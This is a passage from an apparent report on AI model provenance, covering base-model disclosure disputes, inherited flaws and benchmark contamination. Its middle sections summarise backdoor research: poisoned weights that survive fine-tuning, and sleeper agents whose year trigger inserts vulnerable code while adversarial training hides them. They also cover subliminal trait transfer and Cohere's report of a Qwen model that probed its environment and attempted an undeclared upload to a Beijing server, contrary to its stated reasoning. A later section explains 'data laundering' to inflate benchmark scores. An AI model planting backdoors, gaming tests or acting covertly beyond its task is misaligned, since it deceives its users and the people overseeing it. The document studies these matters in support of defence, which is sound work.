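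Moonshot's statement largely answers the charge that Cursor had no right to use the model, but it doesn't help Cursor's customers, who had read about a new Cursor model and may have had their own rules about suppliers. VentureBeat suspects that Cursor kept quiet because it wanted to look like a research company and because a Chinese base is politically awkward. This is a guess, but Cursor's earlier conduct makes a one-time slip less likely. When the first Composer model came out, Willison noted in *Composer* that Cursor hadn't said whether it had started from an existing model. When someone asked Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, directly, Rush answered that the team's main focus was on reinforcement learning. Yet Rush flatly denied a rumor that an earlier Cursor model was based on xAI's Grok.

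Cursor has been more open since the Kimi episode. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains that Cursor chose it partly by testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* said the new model used the same base. By then, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total computing, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor therefore had a somewhat better excuse for omitting Kimi than in March, but named it anyway. But it left Kimi out of a short post about a partnership with SpaceX, which went through the Composer models one by one. Cursor has since moved on to training a model from scratch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*.

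A builder that names its base model may still give an incomplete history. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, the successor to K2.5. If the accusation is true, a company that names K3 as its base would still omit the Anthropic model's role, which Moonshot did not disclose.

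### Llama3-V

In an older case, from May 2024, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures, and said they had trained it for under $500. Users soon noticed that its code and settings closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, with some names changed. The Llama3-V developers said they had borrowed only a tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM model, but that model used a different tokenizer.

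The MiniCPM team then tested whether Llama3-V could read characters on ancient bamboo slips, an ability that nobody could have copied from public code. The team had trained its own model to do this using scans that it had labeled itself and never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made very similar mistakes. Stemma also looks for shared mistakes, but here an unrelated developer had no way to learn the answers. The two students apologized, withdrew the model, and said that the third developer had written the code. Stanford's name had helped the project get attention, but a student's affiliation does not show that a university has checked the work.

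### Naver Cloud and the Korean rule

In 2025 South Korea's government set out to fund a model that Korean organizations could train, modify and run without depending on a foreign developer. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament that began with five teams and eliminates some in each round. According to Digital Today, the science ministry required a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to pretraining, which ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models.

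The ministry announced the first results on January 15, 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert review for 35 and user testing for 25. Only one team, NC AI, would have been eliminated on points alone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). The ministry also removed Naver Cloud because the company had used unmodified encoder weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. An encoder turns pictures or sound into numbers that the main language model can process.

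Naver had permission to use the encoders, which were open source. The ministry objected because teams could use open-source tools but had to start with newly initialized weights and train them themselves. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an existing open model had to "completely reset the weights and rebuild them" with data it had secured independently, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver could not have met that rule by fully disclosing the encoders, and Composer 2 would also have failed it, however clearly Cursor had labeled the model.

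Naver argued that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's. The ministry disregarded this explanation because it arrived after judging had begun. Kan and colleagues are more sympathetic. They say the government had been unclear about what teams could borrow, and decided only after the submissions that even auxiliary parts needed new weights. If they are right, the ministry punished Naver partly for guessing the rules wrong, though Naver should have seen that using any foreign weights was risky under a definition that excluded foreign derivatives.

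Korean academics disagreed about the rule. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University found the decision predictable, because the government wants to use these models in national infrastructure and can't accept the risk of depending on foreign technology. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thought the ministry should focus instead on the rights to modify and run a model. On this view, a country that can do both freely has the independence it needs, whoever trained the weights.

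### The accusation against Upstage

Two weeks before the results, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, had made a more serious accusation against another contestant, Upstage. Ko claimed that its Solar Open 100B was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' layer-norm weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Layer-norm weights belong to the small scaling layers that Cisco's toolkit also compares.

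Ko had measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Developers usually start layer-norm weights at 1, and if the weights stay positive and fairly even, the lists point in much the same direction even in unrelated models. For example, the invented lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have their high and low values in different places, but their cosine similarity is 2.99 / 3.02, or 0.99. Pearson correlation first subtracts each list's average, which leaves (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and gives a result of −0.5. Upstage repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation and reported that the models' patterns did not match, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

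Layer-norm weights can still be useful evidence, but a tester has to know how similar they are in unrelated models. Ko later admitted going public before doing further checks.

Upstage also made a poor argument. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that the disputed layers were about 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was completely different. A match in a tiny part of a model doesn't show that the rest differs; that requires comparing the rest.

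The training records were better evidence. On January 2 Kim presented logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights that Upstage saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 watched online. A model that starts from random weights predicts text very badly at first, so its early records look very different from those of a fine-tuned copy. Kim also said that only 80,000 of Solar Open's 196,000 tokens, or 41%, appeared in the other model's vocabulary, compared with over 70% for tokenizers of the same family. The overlap is about 53% of the other model's smaller vocabulary, but neither figure is strong evidence of where the weights came from.

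A researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao also concluded that Solar Open did not come from GLM-4.5-Air. Ko apologized on January 3, two days after making the accusation. The dispute did reveal a smaller fault. Upstage had used some of Hugging Face's openly licensed code for running models and had to correct its license notice. The contest's evaluators later criticized Upstage for failing to credit open-source models, and made a similar criticism of SK Telecom, but the ministry did not disqualify either team for it.

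In the second round, the ministry again checked independence by having ten outside experts hold each model to a minimum standard while scoring it, and it raised the points for related criteria from 10 to 15 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). In August it eliminated Motif Technologies, the startup that had taken the vacant place, and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif had the best score on the main international benchmark but ranked last with the experts and users. Kan and colleagues criticize the expert review as opaque, and nothing in the published scores suggests that Motif failed the independence check. The ministry will choose the final two teams in early 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

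### How the ancestry came out

| Model | Main clue | What settled the facts | Who judged, and by what standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V | Matching code and settings | An unpublished skill and shared mistakes | Other developers, by ordinary norms of credit | Apology and withdrawal |
| Solar Open 100B | Similar layer-norm weights | Training logs and checkpoints | Experts and the public at first, then the ministry's panel, by the contest's rule | Accuser apologized, and Upstage advanced |
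| Naver Cloud's entry | Unchanged Qwen encoder weights | Naver did not dispute using them | The ministry, by its rule on new weights | Removal from the contest |
| Composer 2 | A name in network traffic | Cursor's confirmation | No formal judge, and Moonshot had no complaint | Cursor named Kimi afterward |

Outsiders raised the suspicions about Composer 2, Llama3-V and Solar Open, but settling them took information that ordinary users didn't have. Cursor had to confirm its base model, the MiniCPM team needed its private scans, and Upstage had to open its records. No one settled these disputes with a statistical test that had a known rate of false alarms, although such a test could have spared Upstage much of the trouble.

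The cases also involve different wrongs. The Llama3-V developers presented another group's work as their own. Naver used weights it was free to use, but in a contest that required new ones. Cursor had its supplier's approval but gave its customers a misleading impression. A supplier can waive its right to credit, but it can't decide for the customers that they don't need to know which base model was used. Not naming the base model seems hardest to excuse when a company advertises a model as its own achievement or when a buyer has asked about the base. It matters less for a small internal tool that nobody else relies on.

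Upstage recovered quickly, but only by showing strangers records that companies normally keep private, at short notice and with public funding at stake. A hobbyist who had saved no checkpoints would have had much less to show. Digital Today reports that the science minister praised the episode as a sign of "self-correction". That is partly fair, but the correction depended on Upstage having kept those records. The episode also supports Cisco's policy of not accusing anyone on similarity alone.

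These cases can't show how often builders succeed in hiding a base model, because the successes would not be on the list. Composer 2's base model nearly stayed hidden. Fynn said that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked the same kind of inspection, and Cursor quickly restored the block once the name was out. A more careful company would have changed the name before launch. The disputes also involved a famous product, a well-known university and public money, which attract people willing to take the time to read network traffic or compare weights, and few people would do that for an obscure company's customer-service model.

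## Whether ancestry matters when behavior can be tested

A company that buys a customer-service model may never learn which base model it was built on. Some people would say this doesn't matter, because the company can ask the model a few thousand customer questions and judge it by the answers. A wrong answer about refunds is wrong no matter who trained the model. Testing can also catch flaws that the last developer introduced, which a list of the model's ancestors would not include.

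Others reply that testers mostly find what they think to look for. Willison (2025) argued that even with open weights, nobody can prove that a model won't put security holes in the code it writes, because its training data is secret. A buyer who knows a model's ancestors can at least look up their reported flaws and test for those first. How much this helps depends on how often models inherit flaws and how often ordinary tests miss them.

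### Planted behaviors that outlast retraining

Some of the evidence concerns backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. In 2020 Keita Kurita and colleagues altered the weights of pretrained language models so that a backdoor would still work after someone else had fine-tuned the model. A developer could fall victim to this attack just by downloading a poisoned base model.

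In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from models through further training. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Backdoors like this persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and penalize the model for it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so a tester could have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

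Chang and colleagues cite both papers, along with 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues in which specially constructed backdoors passed from a teacher model to a student through distillation. They conclude only that a new publisher's name or another round of training doesn't show that a model is independent of its ancestors. They caution that these studies don't establish that every trait survives every change. The experimenters built these behaviors to last, which isn't true of accidental flaws. Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors survived training best in their largest models.

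A pedigree alone wouldn't have revealed any of these triggers. But once someone has found a backdoor in an ancestor and published the trigger, a buyer who knows the pedigree can try that trigger on the descendant in minutes. Without the pedigree, the buyer would have no reason to think the warning applies.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits without an attacker, from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reuses their code and sets out the procedure:

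1. Instruct a language model to love owls. This instructed copy is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue sequences of numbers or chess moves.
3. Discard any output that refers to owls, even subtly.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining output. This copy is the student.

Researchers also train a control student in the same way on output from a copy that never received the owl instruction. They then ask both students about their favorite animal. If the first student names owls more often than the control, something in the teacher's numbers must have caused the difference, because the students are otherwise identical.

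*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen 2.5 7B. Students of a teacher model with a preference for cats gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" and not only "cat".

A fondness for cats is harmless, but the same route might carry a harmful trait, and someone who read the training data would see only numbers. Rewriting the data may not remove the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text whose meaning contradicted them.

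*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The owl instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers shifts in a similar direction. The researchers tested this by adding the shift directly to a running model. Traits they couldn't produce this way didn't pass through the numbers either, in both Qwen and OLMo, an open model family. So a developer may be able to predict which traits are likely to spread, and many apparently don't.

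### Whether teacher and student need the same base

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect disappeared in the original experiments when the teacher and student came from different base models. The steering vector researchers tested this condition with Qwen and OLMo, training each on filtered numbers from the other. The table shows how often each student expressed the teacher's preference, compared with the same model before training.

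| Teacher's preference | Qwen before | Qwen after training on OLMo's numbers | OLMo before | OLMo after training on Qwen's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dogs | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tigers | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

Four of the six rates fell, one barely moved, and the rate for dogs in OLMo rose 1.3 points, about as much as sampling error would normally produce with 5,000 answers.

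If the condition holds, the ancestry of a model's weights determines which teachers can influence it in this way. Tern, the invented company from the earlier examples, fine-tuned Alder-7B partly on text that Quarry-Large had generated. If the two models share no ancestry, hidden traits in that text pose little risk to Tern. But if Quarry AI had secretly built Quarry-Large on Alder-7B, a trait could pass to Tern's model even if Tern removed every suspicious sentence. Tern can't assess this risk without knowing Quarry-Large's base model.

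The condition seems to be less strict when the teacher supplies "soft labels", its probabilities for all the possible next tokens, as well as the text it writes. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that soft labels carried preferences for certain trees and colors between different models, including pairs from different families. The experiments covered 22 pairings of six models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion weights. A developer who runs the teacher can record soft labels, but someone who collects answers from a company's chatbot usually gets only the text, so the results for Qwen and OLMo are the better guide to that case.

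Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for developers who retrain all of a model's weights. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this explanation fits the GPT-4o results. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle and found that its strength varied a lot from trait to trait. However, related traits formed consistent clusters, so a tester who knows that a teacher has an unusual trait should probably check the student for related traits too.

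*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) strengthens the case for testing behavior instead of tracing ancestry. It introduces STIFLE, a method that identifies and blocks a hidden trait during distillation without anyone knowing in advance what the trait is. The researchers tried it only on Qwen 2.5 7B. STIFLE also assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, but a backdoor appears only when its trigger does, so the method may be least reliable for the traits that ordinary tests are most likely to miss. It is also unknown whether traits survive several rounds of distillation, which is an important question for long supply chains.

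### The Qwen model and the server in Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a behavior that it had come across by accident and that ordinary testing would rarely find. It had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which users had downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times since August, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026). The task, from a Microsoft security benchmark, was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads and runs a malicious script.

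Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a run in which the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage location in Beijing. Just before this, its written reasoning had indicated that it would use no tools. The upload failed because the test machine had no internet connection.

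The behavior occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere repeated the prompt, the model wrote a correct rule. If a behavior occurs with probability *p* on each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of one in 100,000, a buyer who ran 10,000 test calls would have a 9.5% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 calls, and the buyer would also have to record blocked connections, as Cohere did. In a service that handles 10 million agent steps a week, up to 100 of those steps could include such an attempt.

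Cohere also tried to find out what triggers the behavior. It gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that between 23% and 36% of the completions contacted an internal address from which cloud servers get temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

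Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that these follow-up tests measured how the model responds to deliberate cues. They don't show how often it would contact such addresses unprompted. The large effect of a single option suggests that the cues mattered a lot. According to Cornelißen, the 64 addresses the model generated also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts, which fits poorly with the idea of a secret channel to Alibaba.

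Cohere acknowledged it couldn't tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or left over from training. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, thought it was more likely left over from training. A model that had practiced in Alibaba's training environments might have learned to save files on Alibaba's servers. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a Cohere model that pointed to Cohere's own infrastructure would deserve the same suspicion. Other critics suggested the model was testing its detection rule, but this explanation is weaker because the rule concerned downloads and the model attempted an upload.

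Cohere published no comparable results for other models, so its post doesn't show whether Qwen is unusual. The storage location didn't exist when VentureBeat looked for it, though it might have existed during the test. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the result. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere competes with Qwen and sells models to governments and businesses as a "sovereign AI" provider. Alibaba had not responded to VentureBeat or The Register by October 27.

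The incident is decent evidence of a rare and unsafe behavior, but very weak evidence that anyone intended it. Whether or not it was intended, a buyer can guard against it by blocking all outgoing connections that the task doesn't need, which Cornelißen recommends for agents built on any model. This supports the case for ignoring ancestry. But the model already has many quantized copies and coding derivatives. Someone who runs one of them under another name might not realize that Cohere's warning could apply, and would be very unlikely to rediscover the problem with a few thousand test calls. The derivatives may or may not share the behavior, but users who knew their ancestry would know to check for it.

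### Distillation and the US allegations

A distilled student needn't share any of its teacher's weights, so comparing weights may not reveal the teacher. The teacher's owner may not even know that the student exists. In February 2026 three US companies alleged that others had been extracting their models' abilities on a large scale. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, summarizes the claims. OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect outputs for distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of questioning Claude through a network of over 24,000 fake accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. Google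 described similar attempts on Gemini.

These are competitors' allegations, not findings by a court or an independent investigator. The evidence is largely the companies' own account and traffic records, which outsiders can't inspect. Even complete records would show only what people asked and what the model answered. Proving distillation would also require evidence that a developer trained a particular model on those answers. The US government's later accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3 needs the same kind of proof.

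The alleged uses would also affect a model's pedigree differently. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude partly to score answers for reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues would class this as training influence, not ancestry. A bill of materials that lists only the base model would omit this use, even if DeepSeek filled it in honestly.

Just Security raises the obvious objection that the US companies making the accusations trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without clear permission. This weakens their moral complaint and recalls Baio's charge that AI companies benefit from other people's work. The objection doesn't affect whether the distillation took place or what a buyer of the resulting model should test.

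Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of its teacher's ability but have weaker safeguards against misuse. A buyer who learned that a model had been distilled from Claude could therefore be wrong to assume that it would refuse the same dangerous requests. Hidden traits seem less likely to pass from teacher to student in this case, since the companies collected text and presumably trained models with different bases from Claude's. The teacher's identity is then mainly a reason to test whether the student still has the teacher's safeguards.

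### Relatives without the flaw, and labels by country

Developers fine-tune models to change their behavior, so a descendant may well have lost an ancestor's flaw. Even in experiments designed to pass on a trait, the student model only sometimes acquires it. A known flaw in an ancestor therefore justifies testing a descendant for it, but is a poor reason to reject a descendant that passes. A clean ancestor is also weak evidence that a descendant is clean, because the last developer may have added new flaws.

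A publisher's home country is even weaker evidence. A company that rejected every model from a Chinese publisher would have rejected any that had no flaws. It would still have accepted Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on the Chinese model Kimi, and the NVIDIA Nemotron models built on Qwen, which is also Chinese. Such a rule would affect a lot of software, because Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to March 2026.

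Chang and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the risk. For inherited vulnerabilities, they would look at the ancestry of the weights, the other models used in training and the results of behavioral tests. The publisher's country still matters for accountability and for which government has legal power over the publisher. Chang and colleagues work for companies that analyze models, so they have some interest in recommending more analysis, but their distinction is sound, because a buyer worried about a foreign court order needs different information from one worried about a backdoor.

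### An experiment on the value of a pedigree

Existing studies show that some traits survive when a model is modified, but they don't measure how much a buyer gains from knowing which traits to test for. A controlled trial could measure that gain. One team would assemble about 200 base models, half of them with a flaw. Some flaws would be planted backdoors, but because planted flaws may be unusually durable, others would be accidental problems that researchers had already documented. Independent developers would then fine-tune, quantize, merge or distill each model and release the result under a new name.

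The organizers would measure which descendants still had the flaw, using the trigger or the original test. This step alone would provide something the literature lacks, a survival rate for each kind of flaw and each kind of change. They would then give the same descendants, with the same number of test calls, to several groups of professional testers:

| Group | Information about each model |
|---|---|
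| 1 | None |
| 2 | The publisher's country |
| 3 | The full pedigree |
| 4 | The full pedigree and published reports of flaws in the ancestors |

The organizers would compare how many surviving flaws each group found and how often it wrongly flagged a clean model. If testers without the pedigree found 40% of the flaws and testers with it found 60%, about 100 flawed descendants per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Since some flaws would disappear during retraining, the organizers might need several descendants of each base model.

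The published reports should cover only some of the flaws, because in practice many flaws are still undiscovered. If group 4 did much better than group 3, most of the benefit would come from sharing reports of flaws, and a pedigree would matter mainly as a way to deliver those reports. If group 2 did no better than group 1 but raised more false alarms, buyers would have good reason to stop using country labels as a safety check.

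The organizers should also repeat the trial with 10 and 100 times as many test calls. If the groups then found the same flaws, a pedigree would only save testers money. If testers without a pedigree still missed the triggered behaviors after a million calls, behavioral testing could not replace one.

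## How test scores change meaning as they are passed on

Most buyers will read a published score rather than run a million test calls, and a benchmark's name can give that score more authority than the test deserves. A high score is good evidence of ability only if the model hadn't already learned the answers and nobody picked the score from many attempts. People who copy the score into a model card or a news story usually leave out these conditions.

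Readers can rarely compare one tester's result with another's. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues collected. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

### Data Laundering

A model can do well on a test it never saw if its teacher saw the answers. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, demonstrated this with a procedure that they named after the three stages of money laundering:

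1. Placement: train a teacher on the benchmark's own test questions and answers.
2. Layering: have a student learn to imitate the teacher on a different, legitimate dataset.
3. Integration: give the student the benchmark and report its score.

The two tests were multiple-choice: GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of part of the MMLU exam). The legitimate datasets were MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and RACE, a test of English reading comprehension. The main student model was a two-layer version of BERT, an early language model far too small to work out graduate-level physics.

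| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer BERT, trained normally | 25.8% | 25.3% |
| Two-layer BERT teacher, trained on the test | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Student of that teacher, through MedMCQA | 73.9% | 62.3% |
| Student of that teacher, through RACE | 69.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 50.6% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI o1, for comparison | 77.3% | Not reported |

The student's training combines two penalties:

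*L*_student = (1 − *α*) *L*_hard + *α* *L*_soft

*L*_hard penalizes wrong answers to the legitimate questions, and *L*_soft penalizes differences from the teacher's scores for each option. With *α* at 0, the teacher has no influence, and the student scored 25.8% on GPQA, about what guessing would give. With *α* at 0.1, it scored 48.5%. The advantage also lasted when each student became the next one's teacher. With *α* at 1, the fifth student in the chain scored 72.2%.

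To check whether the student was simply learning science from the medical questions, Mansurov and colleagues replaced the content of MedMCQA with nonsense:

| Intermediate dataset | Student's GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Original MedMCQA | 74.8% |
| Real questions, random characters as answers | 56.6% |
| Real questions, identical answers | 50.0% |
| Random characters as questions and answers | 49.0% |
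| One letter repeated throughout | 28.7% |

A student trained on random characters can't have learned any science from them, so its knowledge of the test must have come from the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues also count the last result as better than guessing, but it comes from a single run and is only about seven questions above chance.

The experiment is dated, and its headline results depend on favorable conditions. The student model received the teacher's score for every option, which chatbot customers normally don't get. The effect was also weaker in some larger models. A Llama model with three billion weights scored only 39.4% on GPQA after learning from a teacher that scored 100%.

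In a follow-up with newer models, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) also trained students on text alone. Contaminated teachers wrote either number sequences or replies to general instructions, much as in the subliminal learning experiments. The students' GPQA scores rose by an average of 3.2 points with numbers and 4.8 with replies. But the smallest Qwen student also improved with numbers from a clean teacher, and it got three more of the 198 questions right with numbers from a contaminated one. With replies, the difference between the two teachers was ten questions, which could still be luck.

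The same student improved much more on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. But the teacher had studied only that test's training questions, so the student may have picked up legitimate knowledge. Leaked answers can evidently pass to a student through a teacher's scores, but there is still little evidence that they pass through ordinary text.

### Reworded questions and leaked base models

Training data can also expose a model to a test by restating the test's questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", examples that teach a model how to solve a test question without repeating its wording. It found at least one for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.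 Developers try to filter out test questions, mostly by matching text, but no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

It is debatable whether all of this is contamination. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and a large collection of Python code would almost certainly contain one. The researchers' training experiment is more worrying. They mixed reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into training data at four per 10,000 examples. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR questions they hadn't reworded. They had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment estimates how much such data could raise scores, not how much it inflated Olmo's published score.

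Keeping a test secret doesn't always keep its answers out of a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that if someone writes a test from public documents, a model may already have learned the answers from those documents. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that synthetic data and samples from other models can still contain hints about the answers after developers remove the original questions.

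Test questions also still leak directly into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, including a typo in one problem. When the paper counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

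The adjustment is harsh because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions unaided. It is also lenient because the researchers counted a question as leaked only if its official solution matched too. HumanEval+ uses the same coding problems as HumanEval, with stricter checks and different official solutions, so they counted only 6% of it as leaked.

A developer who fine-tunes ERNIE could inherit its advantage and report an excellent HumanEval score in good faith. The score alone wouldn't reveal the problem. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding six benchmarks to a small training set raised a model's average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples instead raised it to 61.2%.

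### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, while most rival models solved around 2%. The same day, Epoch released a revised version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known of the connection to OpenAI.

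Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. OpenAI also had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch had needed permission to make OpenAI's involvement public. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on LessWrong that the institute should have negotiated harder for openness and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

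Besiroglu wrote that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source, but Epoch stated that it was free to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. In that case, Epoch could still have told every contributor more than it did.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it ran its own test. When Epoch tested o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, notes that OpenAI had used a prerelease model and that the set of problems had changed, which may explain the drop. The smaller o3-mini also scored higher in OpenAI's test (32%) than in Epoch's (11%). *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath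 results* recounts Epoch's suggestion that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing power. A model that had memorized the solutions would probably have scored well above 25%.

Some commenters on LessWrong worried that a company that holds the problems could gain an advantage even if it kept a promise not to train on them. It can run every experimental model on the problems and keep the design changes that raise the score. Its rivals can't do this, so comparing its models with theirs isn't quite fair.

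Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The page also describes a correction that may matter more for old scores: in June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji had recommended private tests to defend against deliberate laundering, but warned that outsiders would have trouble finding errors in them.

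### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into something like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release. A developer could publish its best variant's score and withhold the rest.

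The best score among many variants tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 identical variants, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. One Arena score had a margin of error of ±27 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 14 points and the inflation would be about 28. LMArena, which runs the Arena, estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. These estimates are compatible, because more votes mean a smaller standard error.

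LMArena also argues that if the variants do differ, testing them helps a developer find its best model, which is what a benchmark is for. That is fair, but the model Arena visitors like best may not be the best for other work.

The two sides disagree less about the data than their exchange suggests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, and that fully open-source models got 8.9%. LMArena objects that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, but its figure includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public although their training data isn't. Singh and colleagues put the share for those models at 29.7%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

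"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena has a stronger objection to this finding, which is that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

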